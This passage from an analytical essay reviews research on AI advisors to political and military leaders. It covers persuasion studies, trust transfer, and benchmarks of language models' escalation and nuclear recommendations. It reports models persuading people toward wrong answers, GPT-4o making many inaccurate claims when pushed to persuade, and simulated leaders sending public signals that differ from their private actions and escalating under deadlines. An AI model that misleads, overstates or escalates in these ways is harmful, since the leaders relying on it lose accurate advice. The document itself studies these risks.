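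Most respondents (85%) deal with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs, so a sample of ordinary desk officers or ministers might have answered differently. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey.

So far, people have only proposed or feared handing the decision itself to AI. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, imagines governments whose AI models exchange dozens of moves a day, too fast for their leaders to intervene, and bases this partly on a few trials with commercial chatbots.

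### The two kinds of aid side by side

| Feature | Earlier model | AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Form of output | A score, grade, probability or curve | Prose, with numbers if the user wants them |
| Range of questions | One kind | Almost anything a user can put into words |
| Who builds it | A government body or research group, for that question | A company, for the general market |
| Who operates it | Trained specialists | Often the leader or an aide |
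| Cost of another question | High for a new kind of question, low for a new run | Seconds of waiting |
| Repeatability | Same inputs give the same result or the same spread of results | Answers can vary between attempts and between versions |
| How it states assumptions | As equations, weights and input values | In words, if at all |
| Whether it adapts to the user | No, though the people around it may | Yes, to the wording and the earlier conversation |

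Earlier models produced figures that somebody had to interpret, while an AI advisor produces an argument that a leader can read and repeat to others. The makers of earlier models also had to decide in advance what to calculate. RYAN's strength score was no use in a livestock epidemic, but a language model will answer questions about national strength and about livestock disease.

The KGB and the British modellers built their models for a particular problem, whereas AI companies build one product for millions of customers with different problems. Specialists ran the earlier models and passed on the results, but a leader can question an AI advisor in private.

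RYAN would have needed new data and new weights to answer a new kind of question, but a leader can ask an AI advisor another question with almost no effort. Leaders can use this to ask for objections or, if they are careless, to keep asking until they get an answer they like.

A simulation that draws random numbers gives different results from run to run, but its operators can run it many times and report the spread. A language model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random too, so the same question can produce different answers, and a user who asks once sees only one. Companies also update their models every few months. Kane and Chaudhry argue that this makes testing a system once and then using it indefinitely obsolete.

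An earlier model's equations and weights contain every assumption used in the calculation, even if the values are wrong or secret. An AI advisor will list its assumptions if asked, but may leave out some that affected its answer. Its answer can also change depending on who is asking, as Na suspected in Lee's case. RYAN's formula stayed the same no matter who read the result, although the officers who supplied its data adapted their reports to please Moscow.

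### Systems that combine the two

Some systems are both AI advisors and decision models. A user can ask an AI advisor to write an epidemic simulation, run it and explain the resulting curve. An expert can inspect the program and repeat the calculation. But the language model has chosen the equations and perhaps the input values, and its explanation may go beyond what the curve supports.

COA-GPT, an experimental tool from the US Army's research laboratory, works in a similar way. Planners give a language model the mission, a map and relevant military doctrine, and it drafts courses of action within seconds. The planners can ask for changes in ordinary language. A simulation then plays out the plan and counts the casualties on each side. It also calculates a score, adding 10 points for destroying an enemy unit or seizing key terrain and subtracting 10 for losing a friendly unit.

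Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, compares these measures to the counts of enemy dead in Vietnam. Suppose one plan destroys five enemy units and loses two, and another takes a vital bridge without a fight. The first scores 50 − 20 = 30 and the second only 10, even if the bridge was the whole purpose of the operation. The score, the prose or both could therefore mislead a commander who uses COA-GPT. But COA-GPT can produce dozens of plans, while a human staff usually has time to compare only two or three.

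Targeting systems resemble earlier models more than they resemble chatbots, even when they contain a language model. They produce a list of objects or people, and someone can in principle check each entry. In 2024 tests, the targeting system Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry know of no more recent public figures. It would be far harder to calculate such a percentage for advice on whether to go to war.

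People may fail to check a system's output even when it is narrow and comes without persuasive prose. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that produced a list of some 37,000 suspected militants in Gaza. Officers put its error rate at about 10%, which would mean some 3,700 people were wrongly listed, yet reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

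## Is confident prose more convincing than a number?

Lavender gave its reviewers only a list of names, whereas an AI advisor adds paragraphs of well-written argument to its answers. A leader who can't check the facts has to judge such an answer partly by how it reads. Psychologists have studied two cues people use in such judgments: how easy a statement is to take in and how sure the advisor sounds.

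### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is how easy something is to read or take in, and people treat it as a sign of truth. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* gives the usual explanation, which is that people have learned that statements that are easy to process tend to be true.

In the classic experiment, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some appeared in colours that stood out from the white background, such as blue and red, and others in fainter ones, such as yellow. The students judged the clearly visible statements true more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

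The colour effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be reliable. In two online studies reported in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. Repetition has a larger effect, which Dechêne and colleagues estimated at 0.49 standard deviations in a 2010 meta-analysis.

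People can also learn to discount ease of processing as a sign of truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, and found this harder when the ease came from repetition than from colour. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment in which participants who knew whether a statement came from an expert or a layperson relied on that alone and ignored accompanying pictures, which presumably made the statements easier to process.

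These experiments used single sentences, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a well-written argument. The finding about repetition is the most relevant to leaders and applies to both kinds of aid. The Politburo reportedly received RYAN's assessment every month, and a prime minister who questions an AI advisor all week may read the same doubtful assumption in a dozen replies.

### Sounding sure

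The confidence heuristic is the tendency to take a confident adviser for a knowledgeable one. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments. College students evaluated two fictional financial advisers, who had each judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the second and third experiments showed that his confidence made him seem more knowledgeable. Stone said in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) that extreme likelihood judgments impress others.

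This preference can change a decision. Suppose two advisers are each right in 70% of their forecasts, but one always claims to be 70% sure and the other 95%. A government that would evacuate a city only if it were 90% sure of an attack would act on the second adviser's forecast but not the first's, even though the two are equally accurate.

The advisers in these experiments expressed their confidence as likelihoods, so the heuristic applies to numbers as well as prose. A model that puts the chance of war at 95% may gain as much credibility from it as one that writes "war is certain".

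Confidence does not persuade everyone. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers who made several predictions could also seem more expert if they were less confident on average but varied their confidence more. An adviser who sounds equally sure about everything, as the analysts who wrote the American estimates of 1984 did, gives readers no such variation by which to judge expertise.

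### When polish was expensive

Judging a report by its polish used to be fairly sensible. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why with the theory of costly signals, which the economist Michael Spence applied to job markets. In this theory, a signal stays informative only while it is hard to fake. Good prose took education and editing, so it was an imperfect sign of competence.

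Suppose half of all analysts are competent, and 80% of the competent ones but only 20% of the others can write a polished report. A polished report then comes from a competent analyst with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. If software lets every analyst write one, the probability falls to 50%, and polish is no longer evidence of competence. A reader who still assumes 80% will trust bad reports too much.

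An AI advisor can write as smoothly about subjects on which it is unreliable as about those it handles well, so readers can't tell from its style which answers to doubt.

Zhang and colleagues call the resulting error the "Fluency Trap", but their experiment only weakly supports it. They asked 81 people to rate three short texts each, from 0 for completely fabricated to 10 for completely factual. Without any label or other aid, fabricated texts scored 6.28 on average and true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. Each person rated only one text in this condition, and the true text was always about quantum computing while the false ones were about silk and matcha tea. The experiment shows that laypeople could not spot well-made fabrications, but because all the texts were fluent, it didn't test whether they would have trusted clumsier ones less.

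In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) had seven physicians score AI answers to questions about diabetes, then interviewed the physicians. The researchers use the term "fluency illusion" for polished language that conveys more authority than the medical content deserves. They drew this theme from their data and did not measure its effect on patients.

### The authority of figures

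Numbers can impress people for bad reasons too. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster found in the 1990s that people often preferred a narrow range that missed the true value to a wide one that contained it. In a 2012 experiment, Kimmo Eriksson asked people with postgraduate degrees to judge summaries of research. On average, they rated a summary higher when it included an added sentence with an irrelevant equation, though those trained in mathematics, science or technology did not.

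This suggests that technical training protects people from empty mathematics. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board suspected that such training made Soviet leaders, most of whom were engineers, more susceptible to it. The two views are compatible because Eriksson's readers could see that the equation in front of them added nothing, whereas a Politburo member who received a score of 45 would have had to ask for the weights behind it to judge it.

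A figure also used to be a sign that someone had worked to produce it. RYAN's score required a large staff and secret statistics, so somebody had at least gathered evidence, even if the score was wrong. An AI advisor can attach "73%" to any forecast within seconds, and the user can't tell from the number whether it came from a calculation. A leader who asks an AI advisor for figures to avoid being swayed by its prose may therefore get the false precision of an earlier model without the data that model used.

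### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test, in which 308 people in the United States saw the same machine answers with and without supporting prose. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Fewer than half of a pilot group had answered each question correctly. The replies came from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some contained only an answer, while others added a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, or both.

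The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns show how accurate people would be with advisors of different quality if they kept accepting right and wrong answers at these rates.

| What the reply contained | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | User's accuracy, advisor right 50% of the time | User's accuracy, advisor right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
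| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

The first two rows differ only in the explanation, so the explanation caused the rise in agreement. The explanation increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

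Whether an explanation helps depends on how often the advisor is right and how much harm each kind of error does. On these figures, an explanation without sources beats sources without an explanation only if the advisor is right more than about 75% of the time. With an advisor that is right 90% of the time, adding an explanation to the sources leads people to accept about 5.9 more right answers per 100 questions, and about 0.9 more wrong ones. The explanation then does more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer is almost seven times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it is in some crises.

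Explanations also made people less curious. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time when a wrong answer came alone, but only 28% of the time when it came with an explanation. This may be the most worrying result for crisis advice, because a leader's further questions are often the only check on an answer.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One began with the answer that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People still accepted 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. An attentive reader has more chance of catching a mistake in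 prose than in a score alone, which can't contradict itself.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Those who did click were right more often when Theta was wrong (37%, against 24% for those who did not). The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that bad links might only make an answer look more trustworthy. A leader asking about an adversary's intentions will also find few web pages that settle the question.

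### Longer answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of length from that of content. In their experiments, 301 people read a language model's answers to test or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In one set of experiments, some read long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others read short ones of 24 to 34 words, or just a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

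People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by picking one right and one wrong answer at random and checking how often people had given the right one the higher probability. Guessing would produce 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference too small to mean much.

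The models' internal probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was right than their written explanations were. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer before it writes one, and the researchers could read these probabilities directly. By the same measure, the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only 59% to 60% of the time. An interface that showed the probability would have given those readers more information about the answer's reliability than the explanation did.

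### Persuasion in conversation

An AI advisor can also answer objections. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared AI persuaders with people paid for success. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts, with a reward for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They told the quiz takers that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

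Claude was more persuasive than human persuaders, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. When the answer was right, quiz takers chose it 89% of the time with Claude and 85% with human persuaders. When the answer was wrong, they chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with human persuaders. People working alone got 70% of the questions right. Honest arguments from Claude raised this to 82%, and misleading ones lowered it to 55%.

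Claude's advantage over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each further question, which would leave it about four points ahead by the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance with Claude fell from 73% to 60%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

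This is less reassuring for crises than for quizzes. The quiz takers grew sceptical because they sometimes knew the answer themselves, but a leader asking what an adversary intends would not know the answer. Still, the quiz takers lost trust quickly, which suggests that one obvious blunder could turn a leader against an AI advisor that is usually right.

Liu and colleagues also examined whether Claude's wording explained its advantage. Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, and the human persuaders wrote about 14. Claude also used more extremely certain words, such as "completely" and "totally", and quiz takers complied more when a persuader used them. Cautious words such as "maybe" did not predict compliance. These are correlations, and in a follow-up experiment the model DeepSeek v3 used extreme words even more often, yet it was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall.

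The largest of these experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested whether 19 language models could change the views of 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

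The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points. Instructing the models to focus on facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Giving a model information about the person it was trying to persuade added less than half a point on average. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that dense information drives much of the persuasive effect.

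The claims also became less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That is nine or ten false claims per conversation, compared with about two. The false claims do not seem to have made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make facts up, it became less accurate but no more convincing.

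A briefing full of figures may therefore be more convincing than a short one but less reliable. A leader could hardly check 25 claims in ten minutes, and the number of claims may look like evidence of research. Many of the most convincing sentences contain statistics, so confident prose and numbers are often persuasive in combination.

### Doubt in words and in figures

If confident wording misleads people, an advisor could express its doubts, but people can mean very different things by the same words. Sherman Kent, one of the founders of American intelligence analysis, discovered this after his office's 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

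Such a range can reverse a decision. A precaution that costs a third as much as the loss it would prevent is worth taking when the probability of an attack is above one third. A reader who takes "serious possibility" to mean 20% will do nothing, and one who takes it to mean 80% will act. Kent wanted to tie each phrase to a range of odds. Numerical probabilities remove this ambiguity and let someone check an advisor's calibration later.

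Wording can still help readers judge an answer, even with only three levels of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had language models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose and fell with the wording. The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read ordinary explanations.

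The readers' own answers to the test questions did not improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. Unlike someone taking a multiple-choice test, leaders can wait, order more reconnaissance or choose a step they can reverse, so an honest "I am not sure" should be worth more to them.

An AI advisor asked for a percentage writes "80%" in the same way as it writes any other text. This is different from reading the model's internal probability, and Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the stated figures were less accurate than the internal ones. Reading the internal probability works when the answer is a letter, or a short phrase that the model can then rate as true or false. It does not work in the same way for three pages on whether to blockade a port, which contain dozens of claims and a judgement about what matters most.

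### Would a head of government react the same way?

Kim, Steyvers, Liu and their colleagues mostly asked questions with known answers, on subjects participants knew little about. Heads of government know more about politics than these participants knew about trivia, and they have staff who can check facts and more reason to have them checked. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher and opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. But a strategic question is harder to check than a trivia question, and a leader short of time may check no more carefully than a participant paid a few dollars.

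Political opinions are closer to strategic judgements, because neither can be looked up. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study shifted their opinions by around ten points out of 100. A shift of that size would matter to a leader who was almost evenly divided about a blockade, but hardly at all to one who had firmly decided. The models in that study were instructed to persuade. An AI advisor answering a neutral question isn't, so its effect may be smaller, though its ordinary answers still contain the explanations and details that raised confidence in the other experiments.

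Prose is probably more convincing than a bare number, since people accept a machine's answer more readily when it comes with an explanation, even if the answer is wrong. This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies gave people the same forecast both as a score, like RYAN's 45, and as a fluent written argument. If the leader reads closely, prose is also easier to find errors in, such as calling 213 million two thirds of 430 million.

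## What happens to trust when one advisor answers every question?

A leader who has seen an AI advisor do well on one subject can immediately ask it about another. The limits of earlier models were easier to see. The foot-and-mouth simulations, for example, had no input for ports, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to blockade one.

Those limits gave only partial protection, since officials in Washington and Moscow still used their models' scores to answer questions the models did not address. But a critic could expose the mistake by pointing out what the model measured. An AI advisor answers the question about the blockade directly, so a critic cannot make that objection.

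Suppose a prime minister has asked an AI advisor ten questions that her staff could check, about treaty terms or trade figures, and all ten answers were right. She assumes any advisor is either strong (right 90% of the time) or weak (right 60% of the time), and initially considered the two equally likely. A strong advisor answers all ten correctly with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and a weak one with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. She should now be 98% sure that this advisor is strong on questions of that kind.

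How much she should trust its advice on a blockade depends on how the two abilities are related. If strength on one always comes with strength on the other, she can be 98% sure of that advice too. If they are unrelated, she has learned nothing about it and should stay at 50%. If she gives even odds to those two possibilities, she should be 74% sure. Trust can reasonably carry over from one topic to another only to the extent that the abilities go together.

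### What people infer from an AI's answers

People seem to assume that skill in one area predicts skill in others more strongly for an AI than for a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers picked AI systems that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic.

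Workers who never saw their partner's results expected an AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and a person to beat them by only 0.8. Workers who saw their partner's real score after every set learned that an AI was better at some topics than others, but underestimated the differences. They expected an AI's scores on different topics to rise and fall together far more than a person's, although the true pattern was nearly the same for both. When a weak AI partner did worse than expected in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including the two where their estimates were already too low. Even after 16 sets, they rated a strong AI partner about 0.6 points above an equally accurate human.

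This is the most direct evidence that trust and distrust spread from topic to topic. But it comes from trivia, and from AI systems far weaker than those of 2026. People who use language models every day may have since learned where the models fail.

A larger survey, reported in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), found that trust spread less from one question to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. A program trained on the survey predicted, for example, that a right answer about a television sitcom would hardly affect people's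 expectations about arithmetic.

When people did generalise, they could go wrong. Those who saw a right answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do a basic sum, but Meta's Llama-2 solved the economics problem and failed the sum. Each participant saw only one answer before revising their confidence, whereas a leader may see hundreds from the same advisor, so small revisions could add up.

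Vafa and colleagues point out that an advisor can become more capable and yet serve its user worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user, knowing this, asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at elementary calculus. Its user assumes it can do all mathematics, asks 100 questions of each of these three kinds, and gets 100 wrong answers out of 300, even though this model can do everything the first can.

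They tested for this by scoring eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' actual performance. For each question, the score was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight on recognising wrong answers. With α = 1, the score suits someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and OpenAI's GPT-4 came first with an average of 0.569. With α = 99, the score suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, and GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind the much smaller Alpaca with 0.392. The reversal fits the idea that impressive models make people overconfident in situations where errors do serious harm. But the gap is narrow, and the beliefs in this test came from the trained program, not from people deciding what to use a model for.

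### Judging a machine as if it were a person

People who lack experience with a machine may rely on what they know about other people. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) compared how people and ChatGPT did on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT did better overall (82% against 67%), but its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants asked to predict its results still expected it to fail more often on problems that people find hard. They also became most confident in it after it solved a hard problem and lost the most confidence after it failed an easy one.

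Leaders can sensibly assume that a person who can do hard tasks can also do easier ones, since someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. The same assumption would mislead a leader who hears that AI has proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and concludes that it must be able to read a map.

In another experiment, 117 participants chose between a human and an AI 60 times, learning after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on all problems, while the human was right 78% of the time on problems that people find easy and 23% of the time on hard ones. The best policy was to use the human for easy problems and the AI for hard ones, which gives 72% right answers if the two kinds are equally common. Even after 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared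 to type out its replies, compared with 15% when the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box".

Using the AI for everything gives 66% right answers, 6 points below the best policy, while using the human for everything gives about 50%. Relying only on the AI was therefore a much smaller mistake here than not using it at all. It would be the larger mistake if errors on the easy problems did far more harm than errors on the hard ones.

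The same habit can destroy trust that an advisor deserves. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were stranger, as if the chatbot had answered with advice on baby food. Parents who saw the strange mistakes lost more trust, and 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49% of those who saw the understandable ones. Yet one of the researchers said on the podcast Colloquy that about 95% of Dewey's answers were helpful.

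### Strong models with weak spots

Transferring trust can still do harm because even the best models have uneven ability, though they are closer to being good at everything than the models in these experiments. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the models tried them repeatedly.

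The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer correctly across repeated tries and variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%. Each model could solve every group of variants at least once, so they were capable but inconsistent. Questions that required looking at a picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with these than with text questions.

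The researchers built the test from questions that at least one recent model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail on simple questions. But even a small error rate matters to someone who asks many questions. If an advisor is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that 25 answers in a row are all right is 0.97²⁵, or about 47%. The errors were also concentrated in questions about pictures, which is a problem in a crisis. A leader who has come to trust an advisor's answers to written questions could give it a satellite photograph and get a reply that reads just as well but is more likely to be wrong.

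The US Army War College found weaknesses of this kind in Donovan, the Scale AI product that had misled one of the college's teams about resource limits. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long classified war game in late May 2025. When players asked Donovan how long a force would take to move, it guessed instead of calculating. Its unreliable reasoning about geography made its movement tables even worse, and it retained earlier rounds only when users managed its memory.

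A junior officer can measure a distance, divide it by a speed and remember yesterday's plan, so a commander impressed by an AI's well-argued concept of operations might not think to check whether the AI can do the same. A conventional program for movement tables would have calculated the travel time or returned an error.

Newer models can avoid this fault by writing and running a program to do such a calculation. The fault persisted in Donovan because the scheme that paid for the licences did not allow the government to fund repairs. Wilcox and Pfaff also blame commercial incentives, since companies build for the widest market and the army gets the same models that high-school students use for their reports.

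### Testing models on strategic questions

Questions about trivia and travel times have right answers, so researchers can check a model's accuracy on them. On strategic questions, they can mostly measure only what the model chooses, how consistent its choices are, and how those choices compare with those of people or other models.

*Human vs. Machine*, an early study, compared language models with national security experts in a fictional confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The 214 experts worked in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulated such teams. Each team could choose from 21 actions over two moves. These figures come from the fuller version by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024); the conference abstract counts 107 experts.

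GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The newer models therefore matched the experts less closely, though that does not make their choices worse. All three models were more likely than the experts to favour holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more warlike. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, however, were more willing to use a new AI weapon for targeting. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels.

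These models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as history. Later tests drop the human comparison and cover more models and questions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, built two of these tests with Scale AI, which also sells Donovan.

The first, CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, has 400 multiple-choice scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers varied the countries in the scenarios and collected 66,473 observations. In crises with two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and one of Meta's Llama models about 45%. According to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, published in February 2025, all the models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when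 advising Russia or China. The models also strongly preferred cooperation, especially for the United States and Britain. CSIS thinks careful instructions and further training could reduce such leanings.

The second test concerns nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action. They varied the country and, in crisis scenarios, the wording. This produced 9,514 questions, and they asked every model each one five times.

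In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these were threats, and each model recommended actual use in less than 2% of its answers. But a model's restraint in a crisis did not predict its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, yet it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model almost always advised states against trying to acquire nuclear weapons. A ministry that tested the models only on that question would have found them all alike, and might have chosen GLM as its crisis advisor without knowing that it recommended nuclear threats or use most often.

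The answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nobody knows the right answers to these scenarios, but if one option is best, a model that splits three to two between two options is right at most three times out of five. Google's Gemini was the most consistent model, giving the same answer all five times on 72% of the crisis questions, but it was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

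The models also advised countries differently, recommending nuclear options in 31% of answers to North Korea and about 10% of answers to the United States, the lowest rate for any country. In the earlier benchmark, the United States was among the countries to which models most often recommended escalation. The two tests don't contradict each other, because they used different models and counted different things, but a result about force in general can't substitute for one about nuclear force. Some differences between countries may reflect sound advice, since states such as Pakistan openly threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

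### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other in simulated crises, each as the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described without numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

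Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made a concession or withdrew.

The results changed sharply with time pressure. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all of its games without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. Claude won all of its games without a deadline and a third of those with one. Payne describes one model, probably GPT-5.2 judging by the win rates, as apparently passive when it had plenty of time and ready to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. An observer who had watched only the games without a deadline would have misjudged it. Each percentage comes from four to eight games, so the exact figures could easily be luck, but any government that gets to know its advisor in quiet weeks and relies on it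 in a crisis could make the same mistake.

### Playing a state and advising a leader

A commentary in War on the Rocks objects to two popular readings of Payne's study: that the games prove AI will make military decision systems more prone to escalation, and that AI players could cheaply replace people in war games. It argues that such games provide data on language models, not on the people whose behaviour drives real conflicts.

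The four tests also gave the models different jobs, and advising a leader was the job in only two of them.

| Test | What the models had to do | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues | Imitate teams of human experts | How well a model predicts what experts would choose | What the model would itself advise |
| CSIS | Recommend one of two or three options | Leanings between options and countries | Follow-up questions and later events |
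| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of two to five options, five times over | Leanings, and how steady they are | The same, and any comparison with experts |
| Payne | Play a national leader over many turns | How choices build up against an opponent and a deadline | A person who can refuse a move |

GPT-5.2 took part in both of the last two tests. It almost never recommended nuclear use when advising on a single decision. If it was the model that Payne describes, its record as an advisor would not have led anyone to expect its conduct as a player. A player is trying to win and must deal with the results of its earlier moves, while an advisor answers one question and stops. A leader could stop a run of escalating moves that a model playing alone would continue. But a leader who asks for advice at every turn of a long crisis, and usually takes it, comes close to giving the model the role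 of a player.

Multiple choice is also unrealistic because real advisers can propose something that isn't on the list. Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, and the models chose it in 19% of answers about crises and 39% of the rest. In arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the list proposed conditional cooperation, which wasn't available when the only choices were to cooperate or refuse. Most of the other alternatives were close to an option on the list. Some models' apparent hostility to arms control may therefore be partly due to the question format, while the crisis results seem more reliable.

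Defenders of military AI can also object that all these tests used off-the-shelf models. A government might add its own instructions, documents and software, and Jensen and colleagues agree that such a system could behave differently and needs its own tests. Lamparth and colleagues doubt that further training on classified material would solve the problem, because such training makes some choices more likely but guarantees none. The objection is also weaker for heads of government than for armies. Kristersson and Trump reportedly used ordinary commercial chatbots, so off-the-shelf models are a fair stand-in for what some leaders consult.

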